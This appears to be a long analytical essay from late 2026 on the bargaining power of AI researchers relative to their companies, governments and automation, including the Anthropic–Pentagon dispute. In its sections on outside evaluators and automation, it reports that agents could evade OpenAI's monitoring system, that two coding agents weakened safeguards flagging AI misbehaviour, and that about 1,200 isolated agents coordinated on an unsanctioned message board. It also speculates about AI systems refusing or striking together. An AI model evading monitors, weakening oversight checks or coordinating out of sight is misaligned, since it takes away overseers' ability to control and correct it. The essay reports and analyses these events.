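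Refusal changes what an employer does only if the employer can't replace the people who refuse. If a project needs four specialists and a company has ten, seven would have to refuse before the project was short of people. Refusal also removes critics from the project, a problem Hirschman would have recognised. When everyone with doubts moves to other work, those who remain are unlikely to notice that something is wrong or say so.

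Some industries go further and let workers stop work. On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord, and the line halts if nobody can fix the problem quickly. Workers use this power often, partly because most stoppages are short and inexpensive. Oil companies commonly give everyone on a rig the authority to stop unsafe work. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had this authority on 20 April 2010, but they misread a pressure test and carried on, and the explosion that night killed 11 people.

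A similar power for AI testers would change the balance more than a board seat, because executives would have to persuade the board to let a model proceed, rather than testers having to persuade executives to delay it. Suppose that a named group of testers could block any model from internal use or sale for two weeks, unless the board overruled them in writing. To overrule them, directors would have to read the findings and sign the decision. A two-week hold would disrupt the company far less than the three-month delay that a safety team could never win by threatening to resign. The testers would also need protection from dismissal, because if the first to use the power were fired, others might not dare to use it.

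## Governments, courts and public pressure

A government can overrule an AI company's board, which can overrule the company's safety testers. In 2026, officials, judges and voters took a much closer interest in frontier AI. People disagree about whether this reduces or increases the influence of AI companies' staff.

### Two models of outside pressure

In the replacement model, outsiders take decisions away from everyone inside the company. AI becomes a political issue decided by officials and voters, who can ignore researchers. In the reinforcement model, outsiders give staff new power. Laws impose duties on managers and protect some of the people who report breaches, lawsuits make it expensive to ignore warnings, and public alarm gives staff allies.

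Outside pressure can make a company more careful while reducing its staff's influence. Suppose a safety team's objection raises the chance of a delay from 5 percent to 15 percent. Then a minister takes over the decision, and the chance is 48 percent if the team says nothing and 50 percent if it objects. A delay has become much more likely, but the team's influence has fallen from ten percentage points to two. A law that forbids the release of any model the testers have failed might instead increase the testers' influence, with a delay 10 percent likely if they pass the model and 80 percent likely if they fail it.

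*Seductive Salience*, by the AI policy writer Leicht, gives the replacement model its best support. Leicht argues that once many voters care about an AI issue, policy becomes volatile and follows the public mood rather than the merits. Leicht expects voters to blame AI for unemployment whatever the cause, and politicians to take up AI when it suits a case they were already making. The main example is Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who took up AI safety with encouragement from people in the field. Their wing of the Democratic Party would probably have turned against AI anyway, since the issue fits its case against large corporations. Leicht thought the bill they produced was badly designed.

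Leicht had policy experts in mind, but company staff have the same problem of knowing a lot about models and little about elections. Belfield similarly forecast in 2020 that researchers' influence would shrink as AI became more political.

Leicht still expects experts to have some influence. They can prepare good proposals before the public takes an interest, so that politicians in a hurry have something sensible to adopt. Public anger is also effective for blocking policies. It helped defeat attempts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, because people who agreed on little else disliked the idea. California's legislature passed a technical bill on AI auditors in 2026, when much of the public was already angry about AI, so popular attention doesn't always rule out precise laws.

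### The terms Anthropic refused

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the largest test of the two models so far. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

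In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), the Pentagon wanted the same from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and a senior official claimed that one of them had agreed and the other two were more flexible than Anthropic.

Amodei gave a different reason for each. Anthropic's testing suggested that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. The company also thought AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic's researchers know better than the Pentagon how often Claude makes mistakes, so the Pentagon had good reason to listen to them about weapons, but they have no similar advantage in judging what the law should allow.

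The talks seem to have failed mainly over surveillance. The government can legally buy data about Americans, including their movements, from companies that collected it. In a memo quoted by Lovely, Amodei told staff that AI could turn such data into profiles of people's loyalties and habits. Near the end, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* also describes bulk data as the central issue in the final hours, when Hegseth's team was ready to remove vague wording such as "as appropriate" from its own commitments.

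The military had a reasonable case too. A Pentagon official told Axios that the two categories contained large grey areas, and that the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier. Thayer (2026), writing for a conservative think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military needs certainty from a supplier it depends on. Elected officials, unlike Anthropic's researchers, also answer to voters for how they use weapons.

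### The designation and the rivals' contracts

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since a company that endangered national security would not also be essential to it.

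Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have stopped Nvidia from selling chips to Anthropic (Axios, *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*, 2026). OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon within hours, and six other companies later accepted "any lawful use" as well.

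A narrower formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic heard from more than 100 worried business customers and told the court it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

A penalty on that scale makes it much harder for staff at any company to win a dispute over a military contract. In the earlier example, the group's departure would cost the company $24 billion. If yielding to the group means giving up a $200 million contract, the threshold is about 0.8 percent. If the government would also impose $5 billion in other losses, the threshold rises to about 22 percent. The group's threat to leave then has to be 26 times as believable, even though its members are just as hard to replace.

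Anthropic had bargaining power at first because its model was the best available. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, described defence leaders' alarm when they realised how much they relied on the company. But by September, about six months later, 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Anthropic's leaders and researchers had some leverage over the Pentagon only until other companies could do the work.

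### What researchers did in the dispute

Researchers affected the dispute mostly through how others expected them to react. A source told Axios in February that some Anthropic engineers were uneasy about working with the Pentagon at all. Pentagon officials believed that Amodei had written his public refusal partly for these employees and partly for engineers at rival companies. They feared it would turn those engineers against military work, and Axios reported that the officials were furious.

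Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that, after the designation, many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei thought the two sides had nearly reached a deal and wanted to revive the talks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, had himself written to Amodei on 4 March that "we are very close here", but he announced the next day that there were no active negotiations.

Curi later wrote that researchers had complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal, and that any agreement between an AI company and the government would now have to satisfy the company's top scientists. Curi did not say what the researchers had done. If Curi is right, this is evidence that the researchers influenced Anthropic's position. But staff were divided, and Amodei had held to the same two limits from the start, so it is hard to say how much difference the researchers made.

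Employees of other companies also took part, after We Will Not Be Divided had failed to stop their own employers from signing. In March, 38 people working in AI filed a brief in the California case, arguing that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the dangers of AI. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in the Washington case. Rita Lin, the California judge, cited the California brief in ruling for Anthropic. But it supported a point the government had not disputed, so she would probably have ruled the same way without it.

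### The court rulings and the position now

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws to exclude it. It won in one court and lost in the other.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on sabotage by an adversary | A broader law of 2018 on the security of government purchasing |
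| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Whether Claude was a risk | No, because Anthropic cannot reach or change a model once the Pentagon has it | Yes, because Anthropic shapes how each new version behaves |

The appeals court's reasoning could affect researchers at every company that supplies the military. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court reasoned that the Pentagon needs new models and that Anthropic decides how to train them. On this reading, a safety team that trains a model to refuse certain requests may be creating a security risk. Judge Karen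 LeCraft Henderson disagreed, arguing that the law covers deception and sabotage, not limits a supplier states openly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat if it ever resisted.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), and the case was still open in mid-November. For now, only one of the two designations stands. The administration is also divided. In September, the Pentagon was keeping Anthropic out despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Other agencies wanted Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it in April.

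On military contracts, the dispute mainly supports the replacement model. The Pentagon got the terms it wanted from seven companies, although more than 1,000 of their employees objected. Anthropic's chief executive, like the researchers, lost his say over military uses. Even a complete victory in court would not restore it, because Lin confirmed that the Pentagon may buy AI from whomever it likes.

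The courts did give insiders some help, however. Lin's ruling treated Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety as protected speech, and her injunction in March limited the damage to its business. If courts reduce the harm a company suffers for refusing the government, its staff need less pressure to persuade it to refuse. That help is uncertain while the appeals court's ruling stands. The EU's AI Act offers no protection here because it excludes defence.

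### Government control over releases

The administration has also decided when the public could use a model. In June 2026, export controls kept Anthropic's new Fable 5 off the market. Axios reported that several agencies thought it was safe to make the model available again, but that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to approve. It was available again by 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic promised to let the government test future models before release and to assign its own researchers to resolve national security concerns.

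Officials have forced a company to withdraw a model that was already on sale, which no group of employees has ever publicly done. This is the clearest form of government influence replacing employee influence. But the arrangement that followed may strengthen a few insiders, because the researchers who work with government testers will know what worries the testers, and an executive who wants a quick release will need those researchers' help.

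### Who listens to OpenAI and its researchers

A source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that Washington no longer saw the company as a leader in driving policy. A White House official praised OpenAI and pointed to the voluntary agreement it had signed with Trump in September. Both could be right, since OpenAI can cooperate with the White House on voluntary steps while having less say over legislation than it used to.

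OpenAI's researchers may have gained influence over what the company asks of governments, as they seem to have done on state bills. But some policymakers told Curi that they were frustrated with companies that opposed a proposal and later supported it. If officials stop taking OpenAI's views seriously, its researchers' greater influence within the company will have less effect on policy.

Public alarm helps executives as well as staff. Jacob Coxon wanted a pause when he resigned from Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that the companies used his warning to present themselves as cautious leaders just before they sought money from investors. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of future catastrophe drew attention away from AI systems that armies already use to kill people. The Pentagon's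 technology chief dismissed Coxon's warning. The warning gave Coxon's former colleagues more to quote in arguments with their managers, but it did not help those who objected to military work.

### The cryptography request

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. It also wanted them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government that their AI systems had found weaknesses in cryptography, but said these posed no immediate threat to the public.

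In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, so the agency has not obtained everything it reportedly asked for, but the restrictions already change who has influence inside the companies. The few people who can see the findings will advise on what to publish and when, and their colleagues can't easily challenge advice based on results they haven't read.

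There may be good reasons for this, since publishing a way to break a widely used code could do great harm. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because discoveries may not stay within one country or a few laboratories. Around 1980 the agency asked academic cryptographers to submit papers for voluntary review before publication, and open research in the field kept growing. Two companies that depend on government goodwill may find it harder to refuse such requests than hundreds of professors did.

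### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

The word "foreseeable" could make staff warnings more powerful. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents, and a message in which a safety researcher predicted such an attack would be strong evidence against the company. Managers at every frontier AI company now have a reason to answer written warnings, even if they don't mind losing the person who wrote them. This helps safety staff a lot, because they have little bargaining power.

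Companies could also respond by producing fewer warnings. Lawyers may advise employees to raise concerns by phone, or to send them through the legal department to make them harder to obtain in court. Executives who don't want to hear about a danger would then have a respectable excuse. The outcome probably depends on whether the law requires companies to keep written safety assessments. Less than three weeks into the case, there is no public evidence that companies have responded in either way.

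### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators should be allies for safety staff, since they look for the same dangers and the company cannot fire them. Anthropic has let evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised in September to give them more access at OpenAI.

The best example so far is a test of the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. In October 2026 METR reported that two researchers, one of them from Redwood Research, had examined the system for three weeks with deep access. They found several ways for an agent to avoid being monitored. They also found that, when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards during training. OpenAI said the same month that it now monitored every such run for its most capable models. It had strong reasons to do this after the Hugging Face breach, but the evaluators probably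 led it to act sooner and monitor more.

Outside evaluators can also weaken the staff they work alongside. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, a testing team loses real authority if the chief executive can learn from a good outside report what only the team used to know. This matters only when the informed executive disagrees with the team. Evaluators make the team's warnings harder to ignore by confirming them, but if they find less to worry about, an executive can cite their findings against the team.

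Evaluators such as METR depend on executives for access because no American law gives them a right to it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, also tests some companies' models, but the companies submit them voluntarily. Evaluators would be more dependable allies for safety staff if the law required companies to give them access.

### The physicists of the Manhattan Project

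The United States could not have built the atomic bomb without its physicists, but they had little influence over how it was used. In June 1945 seven scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, advised against a surprise attack on Japan. The Franck Report proposed a demonstration "on the desert or a barren island". Days later, a panel that included Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, reported "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", so officials could choose which experts to believe.

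On 17 July, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and had refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, delayed the petition, and Truman did not see it before the bombing.

The scientists did better after the war, when they could speak publicly. Many of them campaigned against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in running atomic energy. They deserve considerable credit for the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave control to a civilian commission instead. In 1954 the same commission refused Oppenheimer a security clearance. He had advised against a rapid programme to build the hydrogen bomb. A review board found him loyal but called his conduct over that weapon "sufficiently disturbing" to raise doubts.

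The comparison with AI companies is strongest on state power. Officials ended Oppenheimer's access by treating him as a security risk, much as they later excluded Anthropic. In both periods, experts had more success influencing laws debated in public than military decisions.

AI researchers have more bargaining power than the physicists did. The physicists had only one possible employer, while AI researchers can move to a competitor, talk to reporters or live off their shares. The difference is smaller for military work, because seven companies have accepted the Pentagon's terms and a researcher who leaves one of them over this has few other places to work.

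The physicists also protested when the bomb was almost finished and the government needed little more from them. AI models go out of date within months, so the Pentagon will keep depending on the people who train them for as long as people do the training.

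## What happens when AI does the research

Frontier AI companies are building AI systems to do their own researchers' work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff once wrote all their code themselves but now use AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and sometimes write whole files. OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the companies succeed, researchers could lose the power that comes from being hard to replace, even if company governance and the law stay the same.

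### Why researchers may be near the peak of their power

Lovely argued in May 2026 that leading AI researchers can shape an extraordinarily valuable technology because nobody can train better models without them, yet they are trying to make themselves obsolete. In this view, once AI systems can do all of AI research, companies will be able to replace their most expensive staff with chips. "Your leverage goes away first, then ours," Lovely told the researchers. Some people were already talking about fully automating AI research in 2026. Lovely expected it to take longer, but urged researchers to decide what to do with their leverage while they had it.

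A more general version of the argument is that AI will make capital matter more and labour less. At present, it is surprisingly hard to buy talent with money, because companies struggle to identify good people and, as Meta found, to keep them. But a company that owns an AI system capable of good research can run as many copies as it has chips for, and none of them will leave for a rival. Whoever can pay for the most chips then gets the most research. One weakness of this argument is that an ability every rich company can buy gives none of them an advantage over the others. Whatever stays scarce then becomes more valuable, and that might include a few people's judgement.

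Automation could also remove the colleagues who would notice wrongdoing. Today, an executive who wanted to hide a failed test or build a secret loyalty into a model would have to deceive or persuade dozens of people. Suppose each person close enough to see the problem has a 2 percent chance of noticing and reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then about 87 percent with 100 such people and about 10 percent with five.

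This can happen without anyone planning it. People cost a lot and slow down an automated process, so a company that keeps them to scrutinize the work may fall behind one that doesn't. With fewer staff, directors, regulators and journalists would also learn less about the company, since much of what they know comes from employees. A government or an ambitious executive could also take over such a company more easily, because fewer people would have to cooperate.

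OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own researchers, contains a small early sign of this. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as people asked agents instead, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal help channels. This surely saves time, but researchers who help fix their colleagues' experiments also learn what those colleagues are working on.

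A company could instead use automation to increase scrutiny by assigning some AI agents to audit the others and report to the board. Its executives would have to want this, or someone would have to make them.

### How much of the research AI already does

By September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, its agents' total running time was less than its researchers' working time. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

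OpenAI published more detailed figures in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that in October, agents working without human help completed 46 percent of tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to customers.

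Spending on agents is becoming comparable to spending on people. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. The 90th percentile was $23,000 a day. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the agents. This is close to Lovely's prediction about chips replacing colleagues, though people answer such questions more freely when no one will lose a job.

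METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying the overall pace of research, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), models were improving at roughly twice the previous pace, and AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

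If overall progress is twice as fast, researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026) explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. Growth in computing power has not sped up to match, so the discovery of better methods must have accelerated by perhaps two to three times. Discovering methods takes both labour and experiments, which need computing power of their own. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, called the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times.

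### Whether the figures mean a company can replace a researcher

OpenAI's 46 percent is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, not of all research. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March may reflect different tasks as well as better agents. The company also says that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

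A 46 percent success rate is also less useful when tasks depend on one another. If a project needs five such tasks in a row and each succeeds independently, agents will finish it unaided about 2 percent of the time. Agents can easily retry a task, however, and with four independent attempts the chance that at least one succeeds is 91 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that misunderstands a task will often misunderstand it again. Repeated attempts also help only if somebody can tell which one worked, and at present researchers usually have to do that.

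Employees' bargaining power also depends on which tasks agents do well. Part of the case for very high pay was that employees could prevent failed training runs, and monitoring runs is now one of the tasks agents do best. A company with tens of thousands of chips at stake will probably still want a person monitoring runs as long as agents fail one time in five. Specialists in serving models seem safer for now.

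Agents have done worst at deciding what to investigate. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found in August that the best agents still struggled with such work. Its writers called the finding tentative and acknowledged that they were known for a particular position in the debate. Stronger models have come out since. In late November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure. As of August, high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote at OpenAI, and people still chose the priorities.

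Tasks that agents can't do limit how much agents can speed up research. Kwa, a researcher at METR, pointed out that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, there is a limit to how much faster coding can raise output. A researcher who spends half the day coding and half on other work that must keep pace with it can at most double their output, even if the coding takes no time.

Cotra's tenfold gain could leave researchers as hard to replace as before or much easier to replace. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and AI raises the work done from 100 units to 1,000. If each person now does ten times as much and 30 of them leave, the company loses 300 units, or 30 percent, the same share as before. But if agents do 900 of the units without supervision, the company loses only 30 units, or 3 percent, when 30 people leave. Cotra meant the first case, comparing it to a bubble in which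 researchers live through ten days for each day outside.

OpenAI's figures suggest that its researchers are somewhere in between. In the six months to August, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. If the remaining researchers could steer the departed researchers' agents as well as their own, the company would lose less than 30 percent even in the first situation.

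### The bargaining example after automation

In the earlier example, a group of researchers left and set their company back 12 months, at a cost of $2 billion a month. Suppose automation cuts the setback to two months.

| | Setback of 12 months | Setback of 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the group leaves | $24 billion | $4 billion |
| Threshold for dropping a $25 million payment | about 0.1% | about 0.6% |
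| Threshold for a three-month delay costing $6 billion | 25% | 150%, which is impossible |

The group can still stop the payment, because managers should give way if they think there is even a 1 percent chance that refusing will make the group leave. But it can no longer win the delay, because managers would rather lose the whole group for certain, which would cost $4 billion, than wait three months, which would cost $6 billion.

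The longest delay a group can win by threatening a setback is the length of that setback multiplied by the probability that the group will carry out the threat. At a probability of 25 percent, threatening a 12-month setback can win a delay of up to three months, and threatening a two-month setback can win about two weeks. Staff could therefore keep winning arguments about donations long after they had lost any power over releases, so those wins would be poor evidence that their influence was safe.

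Automation would probably make departures less damaging to an AI company. It would probably also make them less likely, because rivals that had also automated would have less reason to hire anyone who left. Some of Anthropic's staff will soon be rich enough to resign without another job, but the company would need their work less.

Delay might also cost less than the example assumes. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and over the next week the chips assigned to training and experiments on that class of models fell by 59 percent. About 85 percent of the freed chips went to other models. If a company can recover half the cost of a delay by using its chips elsewhere, the delay costs $3 billion and the threshold falls to 75 percent, which is possible but still very high. Because a company can move its chips this way, staff who win a restriction on one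 model may hardly slow it.

Before AI research is automated, the people working to automate it may have more power than any researchers have had. A company that expects an automated researcher to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars would lose an enormous amount if the team building it left. This supports Lovely's claim that leverage will peak, and suggests that a few people's leverage could rise sharply until just before it collapses. But the team's members chose to work on automating research, so they are unlikely to threaten a walkout over it.

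### Whether the remaining work becomes more valuable

An obvious objection to Lovely's argument is that when machines do part of a job cheaply, employers often want more of the remaining work done. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models when this should happen to researchers and when it should stop.

A laboratory in the model has a leader, who supplies judgement, and members, who carry out tasks such as writing code and running experiments. AI has two effects on the members. It lowers the cost of research, so the laboratory does more, and it takes over some of the tasks, so each piece of research needs fewer people. Fourie proved that the number of members can rise and then fall, but can turn only once. If AI can eventually do every task except the leader's, the number peaks when the automated share of tasks reaches

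*s*\* = (*β* − *r*) / (*β*(1 − *r*)).

Here *r* is the cost of having AI do a task, as a fraction of what a person would cost, and *β* measures how much the laboratory's output depends on carrying out tasks rather than on the leader's judgement. With Fourie's benchmark values, *β* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1, the peak comes at about 93 percent. The table applies the same equations to a laboratory that starts with 100 members.

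| Share of tasks automated | Research work done, compared with the start | Members employed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | 100 |
| 50% | 4.5 times | 223 |
| 80% | 24 times | 482 |
| 93% | 93 times | 653 |
| 99% | 255 times | 255 |
| 100% | 316 times | 0 |

Nearly all of the fall comes at the very end. If 1 percent of the tasks always needed a person, the laboratory would settle at 255 members, more than it began with. On these assumptions, researchers' jobs depend much more on whether some tasks always need a person than on how fast the 46 percent rises.

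A frontier AI company would probably grow less than this. In the model, a laboratory can expand as far as falling costs allow, but research on large AI models also needs chips, and OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease. Cheap labour alone would not let any company run 93 times as many large experiments. Staff numbers might therefore peak earlier, or never rise much.

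Fourie's dates are also uncertain. Fourie estimated how quickly AI can take on longer tasks and put the peak for a fully automatable team at early 2027, or mid-2028 after allowing for slow adoption. If adoption levels off somewhere between 80 and 100 percent of tasks, the chance of any peak is only about even. The dated forecast is for pure mathematics and theoretical computer science, and AI is not among the seven fields Fourie expected to peak first. Data on 2,279 lead researchers through 2025 show no detectable effect in either direction, as expected given that few researchers used coding agents before the end of that year.

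Researchers who keep their jobs may still lack bargaining power. Fourie holds the cost of a member fixed and treats members as interchangeable, so the model cannot show whether 653 people doing the leftover tasks could demand anything. The leader's judgement is the scarce input. If that is right, automation will move power from the many researchers who carry out the work to the few who choose it, some of whom are already executives.

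A smaller team would help staff only if the company had to keep particular people because nobody else could do their work. Ten people could agree on a demand more easily than thousands could, which might give each of them more power. But management would choose which ten to keep. It could pick those who agreed with it, pay them whatever it took, and know exactly whom to blame for a leak.

### Whether machines take over safety judgement first or last

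Some safety work is easy to automate. For example, agents are already good at checking training runs for problems, which is partly a safety task. Deciding whether a strange test result is serious enough to hold back a model is much harder to automate, because nobody has a list of right answers to train on. Lorica noted that much of METR's evidence of acceleration came from tasks with clear answers.

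Automation has not reduced the demand for safety staff so far. EconoTimes reported that the work OpenAI's researchers put into safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September, the largest absolute increase in any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributed the increase to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach, the last of which might be temporary.

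Companies also have reason not to trust AI systems to judge other AI systems. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. A company facing a lawsuit might also prefer to tell the court that a named, qualified person had approved the release. These are good reasons to keep people in the process, but those people may not understand what they approve. If agents produce several days of work for each day a person has to review it, a tester may sign reports that nobody has time to check. The tester would then have formal authority without real authority, the reverse of safety staff's usual position.

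Safety staff could lose influence even if AI couldn't do their jobs. An AI system that can read every test result and answer questions about it would make a chief executive less dependent on the testing team and more confident in overruling the team. A good outside evaluation would have the same effect. The AI system could also help a director or a government evaluator, but the chief executive will probably have it first.

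If critics of the twelve-month forecast were right that companies fund safety research partly to please capability researchers, automating capability research is probably a greater danger to safety staff than automating safety jobs.

OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also work on safety. This might make people safer while giving employees less say. A thousand competent automated safety researchers could find dangers that a human team would miss, but whether anyone acted on their findings would depend on who received them.

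### Could AI systems refuse or bargain?

Even if AI systems become as important to these companies as researchers are now, they would be in a much weaker position than researchers. An AI model can decline a task, but the company can retrain it or go back to an earlier version, and the model has no rival employer to join. A strike would need many copies to agree and to keep agreeing after the company had replaced some of them. Coordination is possible, though. METR found in its August investigation of the Hugging Face breach that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. An AI system could also ask people outside the company to support a boycott. But a successful refusal would give the company a strong reason to train more obedient successors, and many people who worry about losing control of AI would want the company to do so.

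Researchers can also have influence after they leave through a model's refusals. When safety staff train a model to decline certain requests, every copy keeps declining them until someone changes the model. At a fully automated company, these refusals might be all that remained of the staff's views, and they would last only until management ordered a new version.

### Whether rights would outlast the power that won them

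Newspaper printers in New York faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Their union could stop the presses, but computers were about to make typesetters unnecessary. In 1974 the union agreed to let the New York Times and the Daily News automate in return for lifetime job guarantees. The guarantees lasted long after the papers stopped needing the printers' skill, although in 1992 the courts let the bankrupt Daily News abandon its contract. The printers bargained while they still had power, and the deal gave many of them a secure income, but it didn't give them a say over what the papers did next.

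Most AI researchers can already afford to lose their jobs, but automation threatens their influence over AI development. They need protection for that influence rather than for their income. A right to refuse work would give them little, because AI agents could do the work they refused.

DeepMind's founders tried to secure lasting influence when they sold the company to Google in 2014. According to Lovely, they turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them about twice as much, partly because Mark Zuckerberg would not accept an independent ethics board. When they tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google raised their pay and their staff's, and they stayed. Google's promises gave the founders little influence even while it badly needed them, so a promise that only the company can enforce is unlikely to give researchers more once the company no longer needs them.

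Rights are more likely to last if someone outside the company can enforce them. A state attorney general can hold OpenAI to its agreement about who may halt a release, regardless of how many researchers the company employs. California's SB 53 will still require reports from safety staff to reach directors every quarter. But both arrangements depend on someone inside the company noticing a problem, and a law that protects whistleblowers can't help if AI agents did the work and no employee saw what happened.

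Staff who want their influence to survive automation could therefore ask for rules about who must be able to see the work. A law might require that a minimum number of people, protected from dismissal, have full access to the agents' records before a company trains or releases a major model. It might also give outside evaluators the same access. Complying would cost companies a small fraction of what a three-month delay would, so researchers who pressed for such a rule now would have a reasonable chance of getting their employers' support. They may not have long, because passing a law can take a year or more and OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher is 15 months away.
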